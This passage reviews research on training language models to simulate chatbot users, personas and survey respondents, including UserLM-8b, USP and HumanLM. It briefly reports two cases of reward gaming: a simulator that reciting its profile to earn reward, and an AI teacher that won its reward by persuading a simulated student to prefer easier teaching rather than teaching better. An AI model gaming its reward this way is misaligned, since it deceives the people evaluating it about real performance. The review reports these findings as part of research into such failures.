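The conversation so far makes some kinds of speaker more likely than others, and each kind has its own likely messages. Suppose users are either terse or chatty, in equal numbers. A terse user replies "ok thanks" with probability 0.3 and a chatty one with probability 0.02, so the overall probability of that reply is 0.16. If an earlier message makes it 90% likely that the user is terse, the probability rises to about 0.27, even though nobody has told the model to be terse. Kang and colleagues call this narrowing "binding" the model to a persona, and argue that a short sample of someone's messages is enough to do it.

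Pretraining uses the same kind of loss as fine-tuning on users' messages, so a perfectly trained model's distribution would equal $p^*$ if the training text were representative. However, the researchers acknowledge that real training text over-represents some people.

The equation alone doesn't favour pretrained models, since one can write any distribution over messages, including an assistant's, as a mixture. Developers train assistants to keep one consistent voice, and the argument for pretrained models is that this training makes the mixture respond less to context, so an assistant's personality hardly changes with the conversation.

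By the same reasoning, a list of traits makes a poor persona because a very large number of people fit any short description. Consistent with this, Binz and colleagues found that telling models a participant's age, gender, education and similar facts changed the fit to that person's responses by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

### Predicting the next message

Kang and colleagues tested seven pairs of models, each a pretrained model and the assistant (or reasoning model) built from it. They used Reddit threads, WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two collections in which people perform tasks together: MultiWOZ (finding and booking hotels, restaurants and the like) and DialOp (planning a day out). Each model received a real conversation up to a user's turn and wrote eight versions of the next message. The pretrained model continued a transcript that ended with the user's label, and the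 assistant got the same transcript with a brief instruction to continue as the user.

The table gives results for four pairs, with the pretrained model's score first.

| Model | Perplexity, Reddit | Perplexity, WildChat | MAUVE, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 / 23.2 | 4.3 / 5.3 | 0.86 / 0.78 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 / 13.4 | 3.6 / 4.1 | 0.97 / 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 / 32.2 | 3.8 / 5.9 | 0.97 / 0.50 |
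| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 / 86.0 | 3.8 / 6.4 | 0.97 / 0.87 |

MAUVE compares a set of simulated messages with a set of real ones. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups the messages into clusters and measures how similar the two sets are in the proportion of messages that fall in each cluster. A score of 1 means that the proportions are the same.

The pretrained model scores better in every comparison in the table, but the two measures differ on how much damage assistant training did. The Mistral assistant predicts real WildChat messages almost as well as its pretrained version, but the messages it writes are much less like them. For Qwen3-14B, assistant training hurts prediction more than it hurts the similarity of the messages. A MAUVE score of 0.97 is also weak evidence about style, since Kang and colleagues warn that numerical summaries of meaning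 tend to capture what someone said and lose how they said it.

They also argue that a faithful model's own messages should be about as predictable to it as real ones, and report that pretrained models come close to this. Their full results are more mixed. On WildChat, the pretrained Mistral model had a perplexity of 3.6 on real messages and 9.0 on its own, so it wrote less predictably than people do. The Qwen assistants showed the opposite pattern, with Qwen2.5-14B scoring 5.9 on real messages and 2.5 on its own, as one would expect of a model that writes in a single style.

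The clearest difference in behaviour came from DialOp, where the simulated user has a private list of wishes for a trip. When the partner opened one conversation by asking how the user was doing, the real person and the pretrained model just said they were fine and thanked the partner. The assistant said it was good, then asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, assistants expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for pretrained models and 0.9 for people. Some of this gap comes from the counting, because assistants copied the wording of the list, which made their wishes easier for the counting model to spot. Unlike Naous and colleagues' prompt, the prompt here also didn't tell assistants to spread their wishes out, and a prompt that did might have closed some of the gap.

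Pretrained models have a weaker advantage over assistants when the simulated user has a task to complete. On MultiWOZ, the Qwen2.5 assistants had slightly higher MAUVE scores than their pretrained versions (0.75 against 0.71 for the 14B model). The assistants were also closer to people in how often they performed acts such as informing, requesting and thanking. On DialOp, where the user plans a trip, pretrained models had MAUVE scores of only 0.46 to 0.64, compared with near-perfect scores on open chat.

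All of these tests replace one message in a real conversation. A pretrained model that wrote every user turn might drift from the user's goal, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this happens. The experiments also gave every model the history of the person it was simulating, so they don't separate what a model learned about that person from what it learned about the topic.

Naous and colleagues had earlier found the opposite when they tested Llama 3 8B without any fine-tuning. The pretrained version predicted WildChat users' messages much worse than the assistant version, with a perplexity of 48.1 against 21.4 even when both were given the intent. The opening message probably explains much of the difference. Naous and colleagues included it, while Kang and colleagues took their chat examples from later turns, when the prompt already contains some of the person's writing. Without such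 a sample, little in the prompt leads a pretrained model to write like a chatbot user. Its perplexity without the intent was 98.3. Formatting may matter too, since a pretrained model does best with prompts that resemble documents in its training data.

### Tandem models

To keep a pretrained model on track, Kang and colleagues pair it with an assistant in what they call a tandem model. The pretrained model writes $N$ candidate messages, $u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(N)}$. The assistant reads the conversation and the candidates, and picks the one with the best score $s$ for fitting the conversation:

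$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u \in \{u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(N)}\}} s(u, c).$$

The assistant must return its choice word for word, because any rewriting would bring back the assistant style. The method has two versions, neither of which needs training. In one, the assistant first plans what the user believes, wants and intends to do next. In the simpler one, it goes down the list and takes the first candidate that passes every item on a checklist.

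The best evidence for tandem models comes from MultiWOZ. Kang and colleagues measured how far each simulator's distribution of sequences of three conversational moves, such as a request, an answer and a thank-you, was from people's. The tandem model scored 0.280 (lower is better), compared with 0.325 to 0.346 for the pretrained models and 0.310 to 0.407 for the assistants.

However, the selector also makes the output less varied. It can't edit the messages, but always choosing the best-fitting one shifts the output towards the kind of message it rates highly. One diversity measure estimates how many of a model's eight messages are distinct in meaning. On WildChat it gave 6.0 for the pretrained Mistral model, 5.5 for the Mistral assistant and 5.1 for a tandem of pretrained Mistral with a Qwen3-14B selector. The tandem was less varied than the assistant it was meant to improve on, but still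 far more varied than Qwen3-14B alone (3.3).

Results also depended heavily on which model wrote the candidates. With the same selector, the tandem's MAUVE score on MultiWOZ was 0.87 when Mistral wrote them and 0.40 when pretrained Qwen3-14B did, which is lower than the 0.71 Qwen3-14B scored by itself. A developer would need to test each pairing of selector and candidate model.

### Measuring the gap over whole conversations

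Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators over whole conversations, sorting descriptions of users' behaviour into 500 clusters. Each description has six headings: requests, responses to the assistant, background information, communication style, and two standard schemes for labelling what each message does. The descriptions leave out the topic, so two users who behave alike count as similar even if one wants a poem and the other a cover letter.

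Let $P(c)$ be the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones. The researchers report two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel P) = \sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

The first is large when the simulator misses things that people often do, and the second when it does things that people rarely do. If half of real users are terse but only a tenth of simulated ones are, with everyone else in one other cluster, the first divergence is 0.51 and the second 0.37. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence combines both kinds of error. It compares $P$ and $Q$ with their midpoint $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ and averages the results:

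$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel M).$$

To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors in simulating users on coding tasks look like effects of assistant training. It failed to capture users who were terse, businesslike or commanding, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely showed.

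**Mixing simulators.** Mehri and colleagues' remedy is to pick one of two simulators at random for each conversation. The JS divergence of an even mixture can't exceed the average of the two simulators' own divergences, so the useful comparison is with the better simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 0.246 and 0.248 on coding, and 0.226 together. Adding UserLM-8b to GPT-5.4 improved writing, from 0.411 for UserLM-8b alone to 0.401, but made coding slightly worse than GPT-5.4 alone. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which is similar but weaker, only made results worse, raising the coding score from 0.297 to 0.346. Mixing widens the range of simulated users but doesn't make any single one more realistic, and even the best mixture stayed far from real users.

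Assistant training can make a model a worse simulated user. Mehri and colleagues also ran the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-4B on the writing task, where lower scores are closer to real users. It scored 0.557, against 0.609 for the assistant version, and did better on both KL measures too. It also beat the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 assistant, which scored 0.579. The researchers call the result preliminary because it covers one pair of models on one task, but it is still useful because the pretrained model wrote the user's side of whole conversations. The improvement is modest, and a strong assistant can still beat a small pretrained model, as prompted GPT-5.4 did by a wide margin with a score of 0.479.

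### Where should fine-tuning start?

If assistant training makes a model a worse simulated user, developers need to know whether the harm persists after fine-tuning on users' messages. Naous and colleagues trained simulators from models with and without assistant training. Their results for the 8B model show how much of the simulators' performance came from fine-tuning and how much from the starting model.

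| Test | Better | Assistant, prompted | Assistant, fine-tuned | Pretrained, fine-tuned (UserLM-8b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on PRISM | Lower | 36.3 | 27.3 | 7.4 |
| Word overlap with the intent | Lower | 24.0 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Ending when the real user did (F1) | Higher | 3.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 |
| Human-likeness to an AI detector | Higher | 0.2 | 56.5 | 80.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | Higher | 63.3 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
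| Sticking to the original request | Higher | 78.1 | 97.8 | 94.7 |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement on every test except perplexity. Starting from a pretrained model made the wording considerably more realistic, while starting from an assistant made the simulator slightly better at keeping to the role and the request. The perplexity result is odd because more than a million training samples barely improved the assistant, and the 8B version ended up worse than the 1B version, which scored 18.5. The training settings may have suited the pretrained models better than the assistants.

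In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference. They trained Qwen3 models on 62 sources of human behaviour to build a simulator called OSim, starting one version from a pretrained model and another from an assistant. After the main stage of training, the two versions had similar perplexity. After all the stages, the assistant version scored slightly higher on their own set of 23 tests, at 65.7 against 64.6. On customer-service conversations unlike anything in the training data, the pretrained version was closer to people, scoring 75.4 against 71.4 on a combined index. But the final stage taught both versions to copy specialist models that had started from an assistant, so the "pretrained" version also had some assistant influence.

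The most natural explanation for the difference between these results is the amount of training. Naous and colleagues used 343,951 conversations, while OSim's main stage used 21.4 million interactions, about 10 billion tokens, which may be enough to overwrite most of what a model learned as an assistant. The amount of training can't be the only factor, because some simulators trained on very little data also start from assistants. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) trained a separate simulator for each person on fewer than 1,000 examples. In a small trial with two people, training an assistant model with a lightweight adapter was already close to the point where judges could only guess which message was real, and the main experiment used this setup.

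The simulator's task probably matters too. OSim's training inputs describe the speaker and the situation, and many of its 23 tests require reasoning about other people, so following detailed instructions well is an advantage. UserLM-8b gets a one-line intent and has to supply the wording itself. Differences between model families are a less likely explanation, since Binz and colleagues found a slightly larger than average effect of assistant training in Qwen3, the family OSim is built on. A direct test would be to train a base model and its assistant-tuned version on increasing amounts of the same data and see whether the gap closes.

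Developers have recently moved towards building user simulators from assistant models. SFTUser-14B and UserLM-8b both learned from WildChat by supervised fine-tuning, but Gul and colleagues note that SFTUser-14B started from an assistant and UserLM-8b did not. Their own UserLM-2.0 also started from an assistant. These examples show that starting from an assistant can work, but not that it is better, because the simulators also differ in size and training.

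### Is fine-tuning the remedy?

The claim that assistant training harms simulation is separate from the claim that fine-tuning on users repairs the harm. Fine-tuning also helps models that were never trained as assistants. It cut the perplexity of pretrained Llama 3 8B on PRISM from 40.9 to 7.4, presumably because pretraining teaches a model little about how chatbot users act on an intent or when they leave the conversation. In the psychology experiments, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people better than its starting model on new tasks. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations, more than twice the average harm they found from instruction training.

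Kang and colleagues think much of the effort to repair assistants is unnecessary because developers could use a pretrained model instead. They didn't test a fine-tuned simulator, so their results can't show that a pretrained or tandem model would match one. The writing test by Mehri and colleagues offers a rough comparison. Removing assistant training from Qwen3.5-4B lowered the divergence by about 0.05, while UserLM-8b's divergence was about 0.20 lower than that of a prompted Llama assistant of the same size. UserLM-8b's training on WildChat may have inflated its lead, and the two differences come from different model families. Even so, fine-tuning on users probably helps more than avoiding assistant training, and only fine-tuning teaches a simulator when to end a conversation.

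## USP and HumanLM: simulating users with a given persona

A specialised simulator can imitate users in general, or a particular person or type of person. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b to imitate users in general and left personalised simulators to future work. They expect personalised simulators to matter because, for example, non-native English speakers in the Middle East often phrase requests differently from native speakers in the United States.

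Simulating users in general and simulating a particular person need different tests. Suppose 60% of users would accept a piece of advice and 40% would argue with it. A general simulator is accurate if it argues in 40% of conversations, no matter which ones, but a simulator of a particular person has to argue when that person would.

Binz and colleagues found that a few facts about a person barely improve a model's predictions. USP and HumanLM use longer personas and train a model to act on them. USP learns mainly to reproduce what the person wrote, while HumanLM is rewarded for expressing the same opinions, feelings and aims, whatever the wording.

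### USP: profiles inferred from chat logs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Know You First and Be You Better*, built USP from 94,874 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The users are anonymous, so the researchers had GPT-4o infer a profile from each conversation. Each profile contains objective facts, such as age, occupation, habits and task details, along with the subjective characteristics of writing style and "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). GPT-4o then rewrote each profile as a short description that addresses the simulator as "you". Producing all the profiles cost about $1,400.

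The first stage of training is the same supervised fine-tuning as for UserLM-8b, with the profile in place of the task intent. The second stage is reinforcement learning with what Wang and colleagues call cycle consistency. The simulator receives a profile $P$ and talks to an assistant, and another model reads the conversation and infers a profile $P'$ from it. The reward is

$$r = 0.8 \times \mathrm{sim}(P, P') + 0.2 \times h,$$

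where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar the two profiles are in meaning and $h$ is a detector's estimate of how human the message looks. The detector is there to discourage reward hacking, since the easiest way to make a profile recoverable is to recite it. When the researchers raised the first weight to 0.9, the simulator used more keywords from the profile and sounded less like the real user, and its overall consistency with the profile didn't improve.

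To test USP, Wang and colleagues gave it profiles from held-out conversations, had it talk to GPT-4o and compared the new conversations with the originals. They also tested GPT-4o prompted with the same profiles, and PlatoLM, a simulator fine-tuned on the same conversations as USP but without profiles. They gave PlatoLM the real user's opening message instead of a profile.

| | Similarity to the real user's meaning | Similarity to the real user's style | Messages that fit the profile | Profile facts the conversation supports |
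|---|---|---|---|---|
| USP | 65.4 | 46.2 | 56.2 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the profile | 48.9 | 10.2 | 76.6 | 43.7 |
| PlatoLM | 43.2 | 32.4 | – | – |
| Real users | – | – | 82.2 | 86.9 |

GPT-4o rarely said anything the profile didn't support, but it conveyed less than half of the profile and sounded little like the person. USP conveyed much more of the profile but also said more that the profile didn't support. The real users' scores are high partly because GPT-4o wrote the profiles from the same conversations that were scored.

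That also affects the comparison with PlatoLM. A USP profile includes the details of the task, which gives the simulator much of what the real user went on to ask about, so USP's messages would be closer in meaning to the real user's even if it had learned nothing about personality. USP's advantage in style is better evidence that the profile helps, but it shrank to 46.6 against PlatoLM's 43.1 when both models wrote a single message in a real conversation. A few of the real user's messages seem to reveal their style almost as well as a description does.

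Eight people compared 100 sampled conversations and judged USP closer to the real user than prompted GPT-4o in 74% of comparisons and less close in 13%. They also thought it fitted the profile better, by 61% to 35%. The reinforcement learning stage made a smaller difference. People preferred the full model to the version without that stage by 43% to 30% on fit to the profile and by 37% to 31% on closeness to the real user.

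The main diversity test in the USP paper measures the distance between each simulated conversation and the real one it was meant to reproduce, and USP had the smallest distances. This shows that USP preserves the differences between the real users it copies, but not that it would produce a varied population from new profiles. Naous and colleagues independently tested diversity more directly and found that USP's opening messages were as varied as people's.

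To create new users, Wang and colleagues estimate how common each kind of profile is, then sample common profiles, rare profiles or artificial mixtures of two people. They tested five assistants with 100 users of each kind. The resulting ranking was close to those on two public leaderboards. Four of the five assistants scored worse with rare users than with common ones, with DeepSeek-V3 falling from 8.25 to 6.13 out of 10. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that assistants serve unusual people less well. But USP also had fewer examples of unusual people to learn from, so it may imitate them badly, making the simulated users harder to help.

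### Why copying words can miss the point

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HUMANLM* that a simulator trained to reproduce people's words learns their habits of expression but misses what they think. In their main example, a user who likes emojis comments on news about a wildfire. The real comment sympathises with the victims and sarcastically criticises the government's policy. The fine-tuned model's comment reproduces the emojis but leaves out the sympathy and the criticism.

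Similar words can also express opposite views. "What a promising start" is approval or sarcasm depending on the speaker. "Bad idea" and "not a good start" mean much the same despite sharing no words, but fine-tuning does not reward the model for writing one when the person wrote the other.

A clear case of this error appears in a separate study, *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to predict people's replies on social media. One post complained about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real reply was a sympathetic "Story of my life." The fine-tuned Llama model told the poster to be grateful for having a job. That sounds like a real reply, but it takes the other side. Without fine-tuning, the same model called the meeting annoying, which was closer to the real reply.

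### How HumanLM is trained

HumanLM tries to match what a response expresses on six dimensions, which Wu and colleagues chose from psychological and linguistic theories of how people form responses.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | People change only when forced to |
| Goal | What the person wants the message to achieve | To offer support to the poster |
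| Value | What the person thinks should matter | Fairness matters more than efficiency |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with something specific | Somewhat disagrees with a carbon tax |
| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Moderate heartbreak for wildfire victims |
| Communication | Tone and structure | Blunt, with little explanation |

The dimensions can vary independently. Someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real, and two people may oppose the same policy while one is outraged and the other is worried.

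A position on one of these dimensions, written in words, is called a latent state. Let $M(y)$ be the set of states that a real response $y$ expresses and $M(\hat{y})$ the set for a simulated response $\hat{y}$. The aim is to minimise

$$\sum_{j} \left| \mathbb{I}(s_j \in M(\hat{y})) - \mathbb{I}(s_j \in M(y)) \right|,$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the response expresses state $s_j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The sum counts the states that the simulator missed and those that it wrongly added. If the real comment on the wildfire expresses sympathy, opposition and sarcasm, and the simulated one expresses sympathy, opposition and gratitude to the firefighters, the total is 2.

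Wu and colleagues use an LLM judge to compare each simulated response with the real one, and they also score latent states, such as stance and emotion, separately. A single overall score used as the reward wouldn't show which parts of a response were right. A response with only the right stance and another with only the right emotion might both score about a third, and training would reinforce both equally, along with their mistakes.

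Training starts from Qwen3-8B, an open assistant model, and repeats these steps:

1. The model receives a user's profile and something to respond to, such as a news report.
2. It writes either a full response or only the latent states for one randomly chosen dimension, such as stance.
3. It does this four times for the same input.
4. GPT-5 mini, acting as the judge, reads the real response and scores all four attempts together from 0 to 1.
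5. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Scoring the attempts together matters because a judge that sees them one at a time is too lenient. For a sarcastic comment, it might give full marks to both "direct, without explanation" and "directly mock politicians with sarcasm", though the second is clearly the better description when the two are compared.

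After training, the model takes the profile and the context as input. In one pass, it generates reasoning about what this person would feel, want and think, and which of these to emphasise, and then the response itself. It has no access to the real response at this stage.

### Results on HUMANUAL

Wu and colleagues also built HUMANUAL, a benchmark of 216,000 responses by 26,000 people. It consists of YouTube comments on news, Amazon book reviews, Reddit opinions on personal disputes, comments on political blog posts, chatbot conversations from WildChat, and emails from the energy company Enron. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a profile of each person from up to 20 of their earlier responses, except for the chatbot users, because the researchers couldn't reliably tell which conversations belonged to the same person.

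For the test scores, a judge picks one to three key points from the real response, rates how well the simulated response matches each and averages the ratings to get $C$. It then subtracts a penalty $P$ for anything irrelevant, unsupported or contradictory:

$$\text{score} = \max(0, \min(1, C - P)).$$

A response that matches two points at 0.9 and 0.5 has $C = 0.7$. If it also adds some speculation, with a penalty of 0.4, its score is 0.3. The table gives these scores multiplied by 100.

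| Model | Chatbot conversations | Average of all six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 3.9 | 9.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| UserLM-8b | 2.5 | – |
| Reinforcement learning on the response score only | 5.8 | 10.3 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 6.1 | 13.2 |

HumanLM had the highest score on every dataset. It beat the best alternative on each dataset by an average of 16.3%, with gains ranging from 4.3% on chatbot conversations to 36% on book reviews. These are relative gains on very low scores. The scores are low partly because the marking is strict and because nobody could predict a stranger's comment exactly. The benchmark has no human score for comparison, such as how well a friend would predict a person's response or how well people would match their own response a week later, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement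 remains.

Supervised fine-tuning on people's responses made the model worse on average. Performance declined on five of the six datasets, all except chatbot conversations. Wu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model matched people's tone well but wrote too much and often took the opposite side. The scores for stance alone show where this disagreement occurred.

| Dataset | No further training | Supervised fine-tuning | HumanLM |
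|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit opinions | 38.8 | 22.7 | 49.9 |
| Book reviews | 34.1 | 25.6 | 39.5 |
| Political posts | 20.4 | 11.3 | 22.7 |
| News | 10.3 | 7.3 | 14.1 |
| Email | 27.5 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning did the most harm where people were giving opinions. On chatbot conversations, the dataset closest to ordinary user simulation, it improved all six dimensions, which contradicts the claim that imitation teaches only surface habits. HumanLM's advantage was also weakest on this dataset, where it averaged 10.8 over the six dimensions and simpler reinforcement learning without latent states averaged 11.4. The chat test probably favours trained models, because its test messages come from later in conversations whose earlier turns were in the training data.

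These results seem to conflict with the evidence that fine-tuning makes a model much better at predicting what people write. Part of the explanation may be that the benchmark scores a single attempt. Suppose 60% of people who fit a profile approve of something. A simulator that reproduces this split agrees with a randomly chosen person $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while one that always approves agrees 60% of the time. A faithful model of the population can therefore score lower than one that always gives the most common opinion. Wu and colleagues used settings that make sampling less random, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. They leave the diversity of HumanLM's responses to future work, so we don't know whether the model gained accuracy by ignoring minority views.

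Schwager and colleagues found less conflict between wording and content. They measured how far Llama 3.1 8B's replies were from the real ones in meaning. In English, fine-tuning reduced this distance from 0.420 to 0.397 and also brought the wording closer. In German, the wording improved but the distance in meaning barely changed. In Luxembourgish, which the model handles poorly, phrasing and length came closer to the real replies, but the distance in meaning grew from 0.579 to 0.605. Fine-tuning may improve style at the expense of content mainly when the model already handles the content poorly.

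### The study with 111 people

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people recruited online to judge simulations of themselves. Each person answered questions about their values and how they communicate, and their answers became the profile. They then read a Reddit post about a personal dispute, wrote a response, and rated how similar responses from HumanLM and two other models were to their own.

HumanLM's response was the most similar to the participant's own for 41.4% of the 111 participants, compared with 30.6% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 27.9% for the model trained on response scores alone. HumanLM's response was rated "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" by 55.9% of participants, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. The paper gives 68.6% for the same result elsewhere, but 55.9% is more likely to be right because it corresponds to 62 participants, while no whole number of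 participants out of 111 gives 68.6%.

The improvement over both models was statistically significant, though a gap of 11 points is modest when the untrained model already satisfied nearly half the participants. Posts of this kind often have an obvious answer, so a model could match a participant's view without knowing anything about that person. In one post, two women hide their stepsister's passport so that she will miss a holiday and look after their children, and most people would take the stepsister's side.

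The design may also have favoured HumanLM. Before seeing the simulated responses, participants had to describe their own in terms of stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style, which are the dimensions HumanLM trains on. The study included no model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence from people for the paper's central claim that matching states works better than imitating responses. HumanLM's success with one-off opinions also hasn't carried over to conversation. The version trained on Reddit opinions has scored poorly when other researchers used it to play customers and chatbot users.

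### Keeping a persona steady

A simulator may drift out of its persona during a conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns of therapy. It also cites an earlier project in which an AI teacher, trained against a simulated student, earned its reward by persuading the student to prefer an easier style of teaching, without teaching any better.

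The researchers use three measures, all scored by an LLM judge. The first is the share of messages that fit the persona, and the second is whether each message contradicts an earlier one. The third compares two sets of answers to questions about the persona, one based on the conversation and the other on the original description. Scores can differ widely between measures, because a simulator can abandon its persona without contradicting its earlier messages. Gemma 2 2B, playing a patient, scored 0.98 for not contradicting itself but only 0.67 for fitting the persona.

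Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with fit to the persona as the reward. Compared with the model before this training, fit rose by 58.5% for a chat partner, 37.6% for a patient and 20.6% for a student, and it stayed high in long conversations. Supervised fine-tuning did less well. The judge agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, more often than the raters agreed with one another.

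A simulated patient who never improves, whatever the therapist does, would get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes of mind. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions of the patients' conditions, and the researchers did not compare the simulated patients with transcripts of real ones. The results therefore show that training keeps a simulator in character, but not whether real patients are that consistent.

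*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar weakness in negotiation, where simulated customers give in too easily. The simulator was developed at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, and is unrelated to Microsoft's UserLM. It has a fixed profile and a set of concerns that changes during the conversation. Before each message, it infers what the other side wants, reviews its concerns, plans its next move, updates its levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation, and adjusts its tone. The researchers trained it on generated examples of this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward staying in character, reasoning well and resisting manipulation.

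The 32-billion-parameter version did best on 220 conversations in which a salesperson uses tricks such as false urgency. GPT-4o, as judge, gave it 76.6 out of 100 overall, against 60.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best prompted model. In ordinary conversations it only tied with prompted DeepSeek-R1, and human raters preferred DeepSeek-R1 by 48 conversations to 44. Reasoning before each message raised Qwen3-8B's strategy score from 38.3 to 48.7 without any training, and the full training raised it to 60.0.

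Zhang and colleagues treat resistance to pressure as a mark of realism, but salespeople use false urgency because it works on many real customers. A simulator that rarely gives in to it may be a useful opponent for training a sales agent but a poor model of the public. The study used only Chinese conversations and has no data on how often real customers give in.

### Disagreement, and who judges it

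Whether a simulated user disagrees when a real one would is a good test of matching states, and it doesn't require a persona. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, prompted to write the user's next message, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The gap between the two effects is

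$$D = (27.1 - 27.1) - (20.5 - 8.2) = -12.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna objected 16% of the time if the claim was judged correct and 58% of the time if it was judged incorrect. These objections often contradicted the belief of the person it was simulating. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively.

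Showing Luna how real users had replied in similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to those users' rate, but it still didn't disagree more when challenged. This supports the view of Wu and colleagues that examples of how people talk don't teach a model what those people will object to. However, the experiment put the examples in the prompt and tested no fine-tuned simulator. Not all prompted models share Luna's failing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 argued too much overall, but when challenged, they increased their pushback by about as much as people did.

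Huang used an LLM to judge what counted as pushback, and the result depended on which LLM. Huang also tried two other judges. With one, Luna was again less sensitive than people, and with the other there was almost no gap. On a separate set of human-labelled conversations, the main judge detected only about 45% of the disagreements.

HumanLM depends on such judgements even more, because a judge supplies both its reward and its main test score. As a precaution, Wu and colleagues trained with GPT-5 mini as the judge and tested with Claude Haiku 4.5. They also used Gemini 3 Pro to judge political posts, and it ranked the models in the same order. The models trained on response scores alone learned from the same judge as HumanLM and gained little, so HumanLM's lead over them can't come only from being trained on the judge's preferences. HumanLM's responses were also closer to the real ones on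 a numerical measure of meaning not used in training, scoring 45.7 against 43.7 for the best alternative.

Those checks make it unlikely that HumanLM has just learned one judge's quirks. They are weaker evidence that it has learned what people think, since judges from different companies may misread sarcasm or understatement in the same way. Supervised fine-tuning and UserLM-8b are also at a disadvantage because they were trained to reproduce people's exact words, which the judge does not reward. The ranking could easily be reversed on tests of naturalness.

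### Does a profile record what someone believes?

Inferring a personality from a chat log takes a lot of guesswork. In Wang and colleagues' data, GPT-4o rated 78% of users as highly conscientious and only 2% as highly neurotic. People who ask a chatbot for help with work probably look conscientious whatever their personality. When one user asked for words that fit a pattern, such as five letters with an "A" in fourth place, GPT-4o inferred that the user had a vivid imagination, paid close attention to detail, and was a reserved person who cherishes "moments of solitude and introspection". Human raters gave such descriptions 4.2 out of 5 for how reasonable they were, but they had read only the same conversations and couldn't check the descriptions against the actual users.

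HumanLM's profiles are based on more evidence. They draw on up to 20 responses, include supporting quotes from them, and leave out demographic details that the person never stated. They list values and opinions as well as writing habits. Still, they record only what someone chose to say on one website, and that person's response to a new topic may depend on beliefs that never came up there. The latent states have the same limitation because the judge infers them from the real response, so they describe what a message expresses, which isn't always what its writer thinks.

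Accurate facts about a person may not be enough to infer their opinions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave six models each participant's demographics, personality traits and familiarity with a topic. None reproduced the spread of the participants' initial opinions.

Real examples of a person's behaviour may work better than a description. Schwager and colleagues found that giving models up to 29 of a person's earlier replies led to more accurate predictions than giving them a biography written by a language model. After they fine-tuned the models on such reply histories, adding a biography made little difference.

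Neither USP nor HumanLM has been tested with the wrong person's profile, which is the simplest way to check how much the profile matters. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) includes this kind of control in its benchmark by comparing models given a user's own history, another user's history, and no history. If HumanLM matched people's opinions almost as well with another person's profile, most of its success would come from predicting what people in general tend to say.

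## SubPOP, Socrates and Centaur: models trained on survey answers and experimental choices

Many uses of simulated respondents require predicting only how people respond as a group, not what a particular person would do or how that person would phrase it. A pollster wants to know what share of a group will choose each answer, and a psychologist may want to know how often people take a gamble.

Hundreds or thousands of people answer the same survey question, so researchers can compare the share of people a model predicts will choose each answer with the real share. A chat log, by contrast, records one message at each point in a conversation, not what others would have written there, so researchers can only judge whether a simulated message is plausible. A model that always gave the most common survey answer would sound plausible every time, but its predicted shares would be badly wrong.

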